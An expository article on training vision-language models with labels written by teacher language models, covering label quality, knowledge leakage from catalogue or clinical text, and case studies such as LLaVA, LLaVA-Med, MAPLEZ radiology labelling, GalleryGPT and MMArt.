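# Training vision-language models on text written by language models: label quality and knowledge leakage

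## How text from a language model becomes training data for a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. It can caption a photograph, read figures off a chart or answer a question about an X-ray. To learn to do this, it needs many images paired with the text it should produce. For years, paid annotators and people who captioned images on web pages wrote that text, but other models now write much of it. The model that writes the training text is the teacher, and the vision-language model that trains on it is the student. A synthetic label is any text a teacher writes as a training target for an image, whether a caption, an analysis, an answer or a tag.

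The method is most appealing for images that few people are qualified to describe, such as paintings, organisms and medical scans. In these fields, developers often give the teacher a catalogue entry, a species name or a clinical report along with the image or in place of it, and the teacher was also trained on a good deal of text about art and anatomy. Its labels can therefore contain correct statements that nobody could get from looking at the image, which is often all the student receives.

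### The student and its training

Most current vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector, which some developers call a connector or merger, is a much smaller network that converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector, and the converted patches sit in the same sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, they enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

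In the next generation, Qwen3-VL, the default encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest language model has 235 billion, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The projector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. A 512-by-512-pixel picture cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches would therefore yield 1,024 patches and 256 visual tokens. The open models in *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use the same three-part layout. Flamingo, an earlier DeepMind model described in detail in Vo's *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), instead gives the language model extra layers that draw on the visual vectors as it processes the text. In both designs, the language model already has whatever it learned from text, including painters' biographies, but the visual input is its only evidence about the particular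 picture.

Training presents an image $I$, a question $q$ and a label $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the label becomes more probable. The quantity to push down is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid I, q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, I, q).$$

Each term is the penalty for one token, given the image, the question and the label so far. If the student gave the label's next token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The sum does not take into account whether the image supports a token, so a painter's surname counts in the same way as the colour of a sleeve. A student that cannot find the surname in the picture is still penalised for failing to predict it, which pushes it towards guessing. Developers adjust how much long labels count relative to short ones (Qwen3-VL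 uses a per-token loss with square-root normalisation), but this weighting does not depend on what the image shows.

The image encoder usually has a training history of its own. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, made contrastive training a common way to start one. Take a batch of $N$ images with their captions. One encoder turns each image into a vector, another does the same for each caption, and both scale their vectors to length one. The similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ is then $S_{ij} = \hat v_i^\top \hat u_j / \tau$, where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply differences count. For matching images to captions, the loss that Vo gives comes to this for a single image $i$:

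$$\ell_i = \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij} - S_{ii}}.$$

Training averages the loss for matching images to captions over the batch and gives equal weight to the corresponding loss for matching captions to images. The first loss falls as the model scores each image's own caption higher relative to the $N-1$ wrong ones. The model learns which features of a picture distinguish its caption from others, so encoding a feature that captions rarely mention, such as brushwork, probably does little to reduce the loss. The model generates no text at this stage.

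Developers then join the parts. The Qwen Team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as painting analyses, typically with the loss above. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters to train by replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ and changing only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 parameters instead of nearly 17 million. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Its most common form, DPO (direct preference optimisation), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the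 starting model.

### Why expert descriptions are scarce

Ordinary image captions are plentiful but low in quality. *VCap* (2026) describes alt text, the description that web pages attach to an image, as "short, noisy, and fact-incomplete". Text written by experts is better but scarce.

Among three art datasets, those with more detailed text cover fewer works. ExpArt has formal and historical explanations, which Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) class as expert in *MMArt*, for about 3,500 artworks. OmniArt covers 432,000, but only with metadata, meaning recorded facts such as title, artist and date that are not in the pixels. SemArt falls between them, with about 21,000 museum commentaries. Catalogue writers cover whatever seems worth covering, and Wang and colleagues note that more than 80% of SemArt's paintings lack at least one perspective, meaning one aspect of the work such as its form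 or its historical context.

Photographs of organisms usually come with a name, a place and a date. Whoever identified a beetle had to look at its wing cases and antennae, but the record doesn't describe them. There is also less text for rare entities, where it would help most. The Qwen Team, whose training data includes animals and plants, reports that prominent entities appear often and are well annotated, while most entities are rare.

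Radiologists write expert reports on medical images, but they write them for the treating doctor. A report may compare the scan with last year's, answer a question from the referral and skip the normal anatomy. Privacy rules also keep most reports inside hospitals. Commissioning new descriptions is difficult in all of these fields. *R1-SyntheticVL* (2026) calls large-scale annotation "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming" even for general multimodal data, and few general annotators can describe a chest X-ray.

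A teacher model can write about every image in a collection, at the length and in the format the developer asks for, and write again when the developer changes the prompt. Wang and colleagues assembled five texts for each of about 74,000 paintings, about 370,000 in all. But using a teacher does not involve anyone examining the object. Its information about a rare beetle comes from its own training or from the prompt, and its mistakes enter the dataset with everything else. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) names biases and hallucinations (statements about an image that the image does not support) among the artifacts that can spread this way.

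The boundary between human and synthetic text has become less clear. Clark and colleagues asked people to describe 104,000 videos aloud, because speaking yields more detail than typing. Software transcribed the speech, a language model tidied the transcripts, and the team then added details from captions generated by one of their earlier models. They class the result as human-annotated, which is reasonable, although a language model produced the final wording.

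Training vision-language models on synthetic labels seems to be normal practice, though it is hard to quantify how common it is. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that synthetic vision-language data have become "a fundamental infrastructure for post-training", the stage that follows a model's broad initial training. They find such data in fine-tuning sets, in the repair of noisy web captions, in safety tests and in preference training, where one collection, VLFeedback, holds more than 82,000 AI-written judgements of answers. Their survey draws on representative papers and does not estimate what share of training data is synthetic. Outsiders would struggle to estimate it because, according to Clark and colleagues, the strongest open-weight models (those anyone can download) either train on the output of proprietary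 models or come without any disclosure of their data. In image generation, a related field, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that the industry "has standardized on" captions from vision-language models.

### What the teacher receives

A label depends largely on the input its teacher model receives. Developers may supply text alone, the image alone, or the image with metadata and reference text.

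An image-blind teacher works from text alone. It writes descriptions or questions based on information such as a title and artist, a species name, or existing captions. LLaVA, an early open visual assistant, and PaintingForm, a set of painting analyses, both used labels written this way. The approach persists because it is cheap and lets developers use a strong text model. For one part of the Molmo2 data, a captioning model described the scenes of each video, and a language model then turned the captions and the video's metadata into a million question-and-answer pairs about 200,000 videos. The language model had no way to detect errors in the captions.

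A teacher model that is given only the image cannot copy facts from a catalogue entry. *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of 100 million images for training image generators, takes its captions from a vision-language model because source metadata and alt text are "often unavailable, noisy, or weakly aligned with image content". The teacher can still add outside facts if it recognises a famous painting and recalls what its training text said about it. It also has no metadata to help it identify difficult subjects. Two species of moth may look nearly alike, and a wrong guess about the name can affect the whole description.

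Supplying both image and text is the obvious remedy. Wang and colleagues write the general recipe as

$$e^v = \mathrm{VLM}_v(I, M, S, \pi_v),$$

where $e^v$ is the label for perspective $v$, $I$ the painting, $M$ its metadata, $S$ any reference text that the pipeline has retrieved, and $\pi_v$ the prompt for that perspective. For their historical labels, $S$ consists of the five best-matching documents on the artist, the movement and the events of the time. The Qwen Team does something similar on a larger scale, with a captioning model that rewrites web captions using the raw text that accompanied each image.

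Reference text makes the teacher more likely to get names and circumstances right, but it also supplies facts that the picture lacks. Wang and colleagues retrieve documents because historical and biographical facts are "not recoverable from visual appearance alone". That is a good reason to include those facts in text for museum visitors, but it is also a reason to leave them out of labels for a student model that will receive only the painting.

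### Label quality and knowledge leakage

A good label is true (its statements about the object are correct), visible (the student could get those statements from the image it receives), specific (it fits this image and few others) and complete (it covers what matters for the purpose at hand). The first three criteria apply to each claim, meaning each checkable statement in the label, and completeness applies to the label as a whole.

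Improving one of these qualities can make another worse. The caption "A painting of a woman" is true and describes only what is visible, but it tells a model very little. Each further claim covers more of the image but could also be wrong, so some caption measures, such as CapMAS (cited in *VCap*), score correctness and coverage together.

Take an invented painting. In the picture, a woman in a grey shawl stands at a window with a folded letter in her hand. The museum's catalogue gives the date as 1887 and explains that the letter brings news of her husband's drowning. A teacher with both the image and the catalogue entry writes:

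> A woman in a grey shawl stands at a window, holding a folded letter. Pale light from the left falls on her hands, and the room behind her is dark. She has learned from the letter that her husband drowned. The composition is harmonious and full of feeling. A cat sleeps on the sill.

| Claim | True | Visible | Specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey shawl, window, folded letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
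| Pale light from the left, dark room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The letter reports a drowning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmonious and full of feeling | Arguably | Arguably | No |
| Cat on the sill | No | No | Yes |

The drowned husband is the troublesome detail in the label because the letter in the picture is folded and could just as well be a love letter or an unpaid bill. The catalogue confirms the detail, and a good museum guide would mention it, but the student cannot learn it from the image. Knowledge leakage occurs when a label includes such information, whether the teacher copied it from metadata or recalled it from training.

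Anyone with the picture can see that the cat is an error. The drowning is harder to judge because the result depends on what the checker consults. It passes if the checker uses the catalogue, but with only the picture to go on, it is as unsupported as the cat and also counts as a hallucination. Wang and colleagues had a judge model (a model that scores labels) rate factual accuracy against the painting and its metadata together, and the drowning would meet that standard.

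Whether a claim has leaked also depends on what the student sees. *i1* (2026), on training image generators, points out that a caption written from the full picture may describe objects that a later crop removes, so a caption that was accurate when the teacher wrote it no longer matches the image the model trains on. In a radiology label, "the nodule has not grown since last year" is a leak if the student receives only the current scan, but an ordinary observation if it receives last year's as well. Similarly, the sentence about the drowning is not a leak if the student receives the catalogue entry along with the invented painting, both in training and in later use.

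Some details can be only partly recovered from the image. The woman's dress and the handling of the paint might tell a specialist that the picture is late nineteenth-century, and a student model could perhaps learn to see that too. The exact year, 1887, isn't visible unless the artist wrote it on the canvas. A student model that recognises a very famous painting can retrieve the date from its own memory, but this doesn't work for the thousands of obscure works alongside it.

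In knowledge leakage, the training target contains information that is missing from the input. Machine-learning papers also use the term "label leakage" for nearly the reverse problem, in which the input reveals the answer. *MinhwaNet* (2026), which classifies Korean folk paintings by genre from images and text, guards against label leakage by masking all sixteen genre names in the text.

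## Labels written by a teacher that never sees the image

A teacher that never sees the image would write much the same thing about two different pictures if they came with the same text. Anything it gets right about a picture comes from that text, from something about the picture in its training data, or from a good guess. It has to guess fairly little when the text is a caption written by someone looking at the photograph, but nearly everything when the text is only a title and a painter's name.

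### Captions and object boxes

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the training data for LLaVA without seeing the images, because the version they had accepted only text. The images were everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection that people had already captioned and marked up. For each photograph, GPT-4 received several captions and a list of objects with their positions. Each position is a box described by four numbers between 0 and 1. For example, "car: [0.261, 0.101, 0.787, 0.626]" gives the car's left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture's width and height.

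GPT-4 used this text to write 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions, about 158,000 labels in all. The only new text people wrote was a few worked examples for the prompt. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer "as you are seeing the image" and to ask only questions it could answer confidently, either because the thing asked about was in the image or because it definitely wasn't.

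In one of their published examples, the captions describe people packing luggage into a black vehicle in an underground car park. The finished description mentions three people, two backpacks, two suitcases and a bicycle off to the left, all of which match the boxes. It also puts one backpack near the car's "left rear wheel", but neither the captions nor the boxes record which end of the car faces the camera. People usually load luggage at the back, so it's a reasonable guess, but the student is trained on it as a fact about the picture.

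A teacher that can't see the image is most often wrong about details that captions leave out. *To See is to Believe* (2023) shows LLaVA labels with errors about colour and location. It proposes giving both the photographs and the bounding boxes to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. For ordinary photographs, GPT-4V removed the main reason to use a teacher that can't see the image.

*LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to medicine, using captions of figures from research articles. It gave text-only GPT-4 the captions of 60,000 figures (X-rays, CT and MRI scans, tissue slides and photographs of organs). For one version of the data, GPT-4 also received the sentences in the article that mention the figure. A figure caption is a worse source than a COCO caption because its author is making a point about a patient, and the picture is only part of the evidence.

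The prompt only partly addresses this. It tells GPT-4 to avoid specific facts, dates, numbers and names because "these may reveal the conversation is based on the text information". It also bans the words "mentioned", "caption" and "context" and tells GPT-4 to refer to the information as being "in the image". The first rule keeps out some facts that can't be seen in the image, but the second only changes the stated source of the information, so a fact that GPT-4 took from the caption is presented to the student as visible in the scan.

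In the published example, the caption of a chest CT identifies a hollow mass in the lung as the patient's primary malignant lesion. The label describes the mass in the image as "suggestive of a malignant (cancerous) growth" and adds that a biopsy would have to confirm it. A radiologist might well suspect cancer from the same scan, but GPT-4 was given the diagnosis in the caption. One of the worked examples in the prompt handles this better by having the user tell the assistant the patient's history (a worsening condition, then a ventilator on the fourteenth day in hospital). The student then gets the history as input and doesn't have to find it in an X-ray.

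The labels were still useful. On three sets of medical questions, two of them written by clinicians, LLaVA averaged 35.2 with no training on those sets. After training on figure captions and then on 60,000 of the GPT-4 labels, its average rose to about 41. Adding the sentences from the articles changed the average by less than a point.

### Radiology reports

A radiologist writes a report while looking at the scan, so the text is about the right image. The teacher also has a narrower job here, which is to fill in a form with an entry such as "fracture: present" for each finding. Most of this work trains an image classifier, which outputs a probability for each finding, rather than a full vision-language model, but the labels are still extracted from text and then paired with images. Developers used to extract them with hand-written rules. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*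 notes that the rule-based labels in one widely used collection, ChestXray14, were much less accurate than first reported.

Two scores recur in these studies. With $TP$ for findings correctly marked present, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses, the quality of the labels is usually

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

which is 1 for perfect labels and ignores the many easy cases where everyone agrees that nothing is there. For the classifier the usual score is AUC, the probability that a random image with the finding gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

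*Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) was an early test with an open model. Its system, MAPLEZ, asked a 70-billion-parameter language model a series of short questions about each report. Hospitals can run this model on their own machines. MAPLEZ reached an F1 of 0.939 on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, when compared with labels that people had written from the same reports, but only 0.732 when compared with radiologists who had looked at the X-rays.

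Much of that drop comes from disagreement between radiologists. On 109 X-rays with several readers, an individual radiologist scored 0.695 against the majority vote of three others, and MAPLEZ scored 0.757. So a label extracted from one radiologist's report was about as good as a second radiologist's opinion, at least for the four findings in that comparison.

The classifier results are more convincing because radiologists, not the teacher, labelled the test images directly. A classifier trained on MAPLEZ labels reached an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.912 and 0.890 for classifiers trained on the output of two rule-based systems. For collapsed lungs, its AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.943 for another group's classifier trained on labels that radiologists had made from the images.

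MAPLEZ also has a category, "stable", for findings that a report only compares with an earlier one. A phrase like "unchanged effusion" may not make clear what the earlier report described, and the prompt doesn't include that report. When Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues left these cases out of training, the score rose from 0.927 to 0.929, which was not a statistically significant gain.

Newer models label reports accurately. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 relabel about 24,000 reports in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, for 18 kinds of abnormality. They told it not to infer anything from general medical knowledge. Measured against radiologists' reading of 100 reports, its labels had an F1 of 95.1%, compared with 93.8% for the collection's original labels. A majority vote of three language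 models reached 96.0%.

Agreement was well below the average for enlarged lymph nodes, where GPT-5.4 and the original labels agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.309, where 1 is perfect agreement). Radiologists reviewed 99 of the disputed cases and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91. Some of the original labels seem to be positive only because the report mentioned small nodes. Yamagishi and colleagues did not train a classifier, and they point out that their reference labels also come from the report text, so none of these figures measures accuracy against the scans.

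Many reports can also contain errors even when the accuracy per label is high. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, used GPT-4o to label German reports of collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays. It got 98.6% of labels right, but only 71% to 86% of reports had every label right. An elbow report has 29 labels, so if errors were independent, about $0.986^{29} \approx 66\%$ of elbow reports would have no errors. The actual figures were slightly higher, 71% and 74%, so the errors cluster in difficult reports.

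Kreutzer and colleagues' classifiers averaged AUCs between 0.76 and 0.81. AUCs for individual findings ranged from about 0.95 for a broken collarbone to 0.59 for swelling around it. It's hard to know how much of the weakness came from the labels, because swelling is rare in the data and hard to see on an X-ray, and the team did not train a second classifier on human labels for comparison.

*GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) compared labels extracted by a language model with curated labels on Merlin, a collection of CT scans. The same image encoder reached an AUC of 87.4% with the extracted labels and 85.8% with the curated ones. When a radiologist reviewed 565 of the extracted labels, only three were outright false positives. The most common error, with 82 cases, was marking a finding as uncertain when the radiologist considered it present. The training procedure skips uncertain labels,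 which may partly explain why the errors did so little harm.

Language models in these studies have trouble with uncertain wording. Kreutzer and colleagues found doubtful findings in 78 of their elbow reports, and GPT-4o flagged only 48. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) fine-tuned small models to pick out findings in chest reports. The models got an F1 of 0.96 for findings the radiologist had ruled out but 0.75 for uncertain ones. Developers also differ on how to label a doubtful finding. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* counts "cannot exclude" as diseased, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues tried counting doubtful findings as positive and as negative and saw no significant difference.

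Better language models should fix most of that, but they can't recover findings the radiologist left out of the report. Kreutzer and colleagues and Yamagishi and colleagues both count an unmentioned finding as absent, which is usually right but gives a wrong label when the radiologist skipped something visible. What radiologists consider worth reporting also varies by place. Li, Ming and colleagues found that Chinese radiologists re-reading CT-RATE scans labelled positive for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) would have reported it in only 33.9% of cases. If the same scans had been reported in a Chinese hospital, most of their hernia labels would have been negative, even if the language model had made no mistakes.

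### PaintingForm: a title and a painter's name

In *GalleryGPT*, Bin, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave their teachers, GPT-4 and Gemini, far less information, only the title of each painting and the name of the painter. Instead of hiring art critics, they asked the models to write formal analyses, which describe how a painting looks (composition, colour, line, light) and leave aside its history and meaning.

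Bin and colleagues began the project after noticing a failure in existing models. When they showed GPT-4V and Gemini an obscure, untitled picture, both mistook it for a different painting. GPT-4V identified it as Vermeer's *The Astronomer* and based part of its analysis on memorized information about Vermeer. Bin and colleagues wanted a student model that would rely on the picture instead. They planned to collect what language models had memorized about known paintings, remove the names, and train the student to produce the same text from the image.

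This requires paintings that the teachers remember. Bin and colleagues took an online gallery's 500 most popular paintings and 18,795 others by 48 popular artists, for a total of 19,295. They asked Gemini whether it knew each painting, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. They dropped the paintings for which it answered "no" and those without a definite title, which left 18,526.

The filter is hard to trust because it removed only 4% of the paintings. Gemini could answer "yes" without giving any fact about the work, and GPT-4, which also wrote analyses, was not asked the question. Apart from the 500 most popular works, the collection has about 375 paintings per artist, and 1,458 by Van Gogh. People have written at length about only a few dozen of those. For the rest, a language model may know little beyond the painter's habits. A title may not identify a particular painting. Monet called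 many canvases *Water Lilies*, and a paragraph written from the title and his name would suit any of them.

Next, to choose perspectives for each painting, both teachers picked up to five important aspects from a list of ten, and Bin and colleagues kept the ones that both had picked. Composition, light and shadow, colour palette, and form and shape came up most often; scale and proportion remained for only eight paintings. Agreement is weak evidence of quality here, because two models trained on text about Caravaggio will agree on light and shadow for any of his paintings.

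The teachers then wrote an overall analysis of each painting and separate paragraphs on the chosen aspects, about 50,000 texts altogether. The prompt tells the teacher to write as a professional art critic and discuss only visual characteristics, and it forbids, in capital letters, any mention of the title or the artist. Bin and colleagues argue that without the names a student cannot rely on what it learned about the painting from text and has to match the words to what is in the picture. However, removing the names may not hide the painting's identity. The argument also requires the words to fit the picture, which the ban does not ensure.

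The analyses probably fit the most famous works, since so much of what people have written about *The Starry Night* describes what it looks like. How quickly the fit worsens for less famous works is unknown, because neither the article nor its supplement reports a human check of the analyses against the paintings. Bin and colleagues also did not train a version on analyses written without the naming ban, so the ban's effect on the student is unknown too.

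### What GalleryGPT learned

To make the student, GalleryGPT, Bin and colleagues started from ShareGPT4V-7B, an open LLaVA-type model that was already good at describing pictures, and trained LoRA modules in its language model for 10,000 steps. They kept the image encoder frozen, so it could not learn to extract new information about brushwork or colour. Any improvement had to come from how the rest of the model used the encoder's existing features.

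Of the 18,526 paintings, 13,526 went into training. The other 5,000 were for testing, and Bin and colleagues chose less popular ones, going by how many visitors had put them on a wishlist. They scored each model's analysis with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the model's text that also occur in a reference text, and $b$ is a penalty for text that is too short. GalleryGPT scored 21.23, while its base model scored 12.38. GalleryGPT also scored higher on three similar measures.

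GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the reference analyses for the test paintings. GalleryGPT had trained on thousands of paragraphs by the same two models, but the base model hadn't. Some of their stock phrases recur in the published samples, where three different answers contain "is a testament to the mastery of". A student model can match many four-word sequences in the references by learning such phrases, without using the image.

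The choice of test paintings makes this worse. The test set contains less popular works, which is normally good practice because a student is less likely to have seen them in training. But the teachers had to describe these works without seeing them, and their own training was least likely to have covered them. If a reference describes a window that isn't in the painting, a student scores higher by inventing the window too. Even a perfect reference is only one of many reasonable analyses. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why a judge model gave their own formal analyses a middling 3.03 out of 5 for depth, even though the teacher that wrote them was given the paintings.

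Gains are much smaller on tests whose answers came from elsewhere. The table gives the percentage correct, the number of test items gained, and the best result Bin and colleagues list for a model trained on the task.

| Test | Base model | GalleryGPT | Gain in items | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArtBench: name the style | 31.7 | 34.0 | 23 of 1,000 | not given |
| AQUA: questions about art | 23.62 | 24.08 | 6 of 1,270 | 55.50 |
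| ArtQuest: questions that need the image | 7.91 | 9.51 | 103 of 6,414 | 50.2 |
| ArtQuest-Type: name the type of painting | 38.07 | 43.94 | 63 of 1,069 | 81.8 |

The six-question difference on AQUA could easily be luck, and so could the ArtBench result, since each ArtBench score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The two ArtQuest gains are too large to be chance, but they may not reflect better vision. The three question sets are scored by looking for the expected words in the model's answer, and a student trained for 10,000 steps on the vocabulary of art criticism is more likely to use those words. Bin and colleagues suspect that answer format explains why one of the other models did badly.

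The published samples also support this. For a picture of a woman sewing, three other models describe a garden, while GalleryGPT describes "a domestic setting" with an ornate chair and patterned fabric. For a picture of a man with a horse, the others describe a brown or chestnut animal and the man holding its reins, while GalleryGPT describes a black horse with flared nostrils and omits the man. Bin and colleagues present both descriptions as successes because they cover more aspects of form. They acknowledge only one failure, in which GalleryGPT mistook a vase of flowers for a bronze candlestick, and they attribute it to weak visual perception.

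The other models could be wrong about the garden and the horse, though it would be odd for all three to make the same mistake. One sample shows an error without comparison to other models, because GalleryGPT's two answers about the same portrait contradict each other. In the same conversation, they describe the young woman's gaze first as "directed towards the viewer" and then as "averted", both of which people often write about portraits.

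These few samples can't establish how often GalleryGPT gets a painting wrong or whether the labels cause the errors. It did learn to write in the form its makers wanted, discussing composition and light where the base model mostly lists what is in a picture. It scored about the same as the base model on four general tests, but the evidence that it sees paintings better is weak.

### Scoring a student against its teacher's text

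The BLEU comparison is a later example of a practice that began with LLaVA, in which a model is scored against answers that a language model wrote without the image. To test LLaVA, Liu and colleagues took 30 photographs and generated 90 questions with the same method that had produced the training data. Text-only GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each question from the photograph's captions and bounding boxes. It then scored both its own answer and LLaVA's out of ten, again without the photograph. LLaVA's total score was 85.1% of GPT-4's.

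GPT-4 supplied the training labels, the reference answers and the scores. LLaVA did best on reasoning questions (96.5%) and worst on detailed description (75.3%), as one would expect if the score depends partly on how much an answer sounds like GPT-4. A model can write a plausible paragraph about the difficulty of fitting luggage into a car with little information from the picture. A second test used a more varied set of 24 images, with detailed descriptions written by people, and LLaVA's overall score was 67.3%. Those images were also harder, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of the reference text.

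In medicine, the reference answers could include details that no student could see in the image. Li, Wong and colleagues used the same method for LLaVA-Med, which earned 50.2% of GPT-4's marks over 193 questions. One of the images is a chest X-ray whose caption dates it to the second day of the patient's stay and describes "rapidly worsening" shadows in the lungs. GPT-4's reference answer repeats both details. A single X-ray shows neither the day nor the worsening, so a student that describes only what is visible gives a less complete answer than the reference and can lose marks. Li, Wong and colleagues treat GPT-4's answers as an upper bound and concede that the comparison isn't fair.

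Later work also reuses reference texts like these. *ArtSeek* (2025) includes PaintingForm among its test tasks, with the same request for "a coherent paragraph of formal analysis", so it evaluates models that had no part in the original project against what GPT-4 and Gemini recalled about the paintings.

A better test of GalleryGPT would use a small set of paintings with analyses by people who had looked at them, just as the MAPLEZ classifiers were tested on X-rays that radiologists had labelled by looking at them. A cheaper control, which needs no experts, would be to train a second student on the same 50,000 paragraphs, shuffled so that each goes with the wrong painting. That student would learn the teachers' style but nothing about any particular painting, so only GalleryGPT's lead over it could count as learning from the image. Bin and colleagues report no such control.

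## Prompts and reference texts that confine a label to one perspective

Instructing the PaintingForm teacher models to describe only visual characteristics couldn't make their descriptions accurate, because the models didn't receive the images. Most teacher models now receive the image, often with a catalogue entry or species name, and could write about almost anything, so developers use the prompt to restrict them to one perspective.

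### The parts of the prompt

A prompt of this kind has up to five parts: the aspect to cover, the aspects to leave out, some reference text, one or more example labels and a length limit. The invented prompt below, for the invented painting of the woman in the grey shawl, confines the label to composition and light.

| Line of the prompt | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| "Describe how this painting is composed and lit." | A general caption that lists the things in the room |
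| "Do not mention the title, artist, date, story or mood." | The painter's name, the year 1887, "full of feeling" |
| "Catalogue entry: [text]. Use it only to name things you can see." | Calling the shawl a blanket and, if the teacher obeys, the drowned husband |
| "Example: 'A white tablecloth, lit from the right, fills the lower third.'" | Vague praise such as "harmonious", and labels in a dozen different formats |
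| "Write 40 to 60 words. Leave out anything you are unsure of." | Padding and, with luck, the cat |

Some of these lines cause problems that others have to correct. The catalogue entry makes the teacher less likely to misname what it sees, but it also makes it possible for the teacher to copy the drowning. The teacher may also copy details from the example, and describe light from the right in paintings lit from the left. A minimum length is risky for a nearly blank canvas, because a teacher that runs out of things to describe may invent some.

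### How well models obey a ban

In *Don't Say It!* (2026), language models play Taboo, a party game where players describe a word without using certain related words. When the models weren't given the forbidden words, they followed the rules in only 25% to 34% of their descriptions. Listing the words in the prompt removed most but not all violations. Constrained decoding, which blocks those words during generation, worked better. With it, the small open model Gemma 3 4B followed the rules 96% to 98% of the time.

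*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines failures inside one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,500 prompts that each forbid a single word. The instruction made the forbidden word less probable when the model obeyed, but lowered the probability much less or not at all when it disobeyed. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), a ban sometimes made the word more likely to appear. This effect was strongest when the models also had to deal with distracting text on a related subject, and a catalogue entry is also text on a related subject.

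These experiments used fairly small models and single words. The best current models probably do better, but the teachers in the art dataset below are also small. Constrained decoding is of limited use for these teachers because it can block specific words but not every way of expressing knowledge from outside the perspective. If software blocks "Monet" and "1887", a teacher can still write that a picture is a late work by a painter who was losing his sight.

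Some developers therefore add a human check. For a test set in *SenseBench*, Zhong, An and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write reference descriptions of damaged satellite images. They gave it the damaged image, a clean version and a record of the damage, but told it to describe only what was visible. People then reviewed the descriptions to correct unsupported claims and remove traces of the hidden inputs.

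### Content, form and context

Researchers were separating the aspects of a painting before language models could follow prompts like these. For *Explain Me the Painting* (2021), Bai, Nakashima and Garcia had crowd workers sort 33,543 sentences from SemArt's museum commentaries into content, form and context, and then trained a text generator to write a sentence on each topic. One version had a separate decoder for each topic. Another had a single decoder that took the topic as an input, plus a classifier that penalised off-topic sentences.

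Bai and colleagues also dealt with facts that can't be determined from the picture. They replaced names, places and dates in the training sentences with blanks, which a different model later filled from Wikipedia. One commentary includes Vasari's story that Signorelli painted the dead Christ as his own son, who had died of plague in 1502. Blanks replace Vasari, Signorelli, Christ and the year, but the son's death and the plague remain, so the generator still has to learn to produce them from a picture.

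### MMArt's five texts

Wang and colleagues kept these three topics for MMArt and added emotion. They started with 75,336 paintings from WikiArt, an online gallery, covering 20 styles from the fifteenth century to the present. They wanted each text to come from a model suited to its perspective, so the teacher models and their inputs differ. The last column below follows the prompts they published on the project's website.

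| Text | Teacher | Input | What the prompt forbids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | Qwen3-VL-8B | Image, title, artist | Artistic terms, historical facts, the artist's name |
| Formal | GalleryGPT | Image | What the painting depicts, historical context |
| Emotional | Qwen3-VL-8B | Image, title, artist, viewers' reactions | Writing in the first person |
| Historical | Qwen3-VL-8B | Image, title, artist, style, date, retrieved text | Visual elements, colours, brushwork, composition, unsupported details |
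| Merged | Qwen3-8B, a text-only model | Title, artist, the four other texts | Headings, bullet points, "This painting" as an opening |

The published prompts are less restrictive than the article describes. According to the article, the narrative prompt prohibits symbolic, historical and emotional reference and limits the teacher to what it can observe. The published version includes instructions to describe what "is happening or might be happening in the scene" and to focus on storytelling, implied action and atmosphere. A teacher following these instructions could write that the woman in the grey shawl has just had terrible news. The prompt also supplies the artist's name and bans the teacher from using it, but doesn't ban the title.

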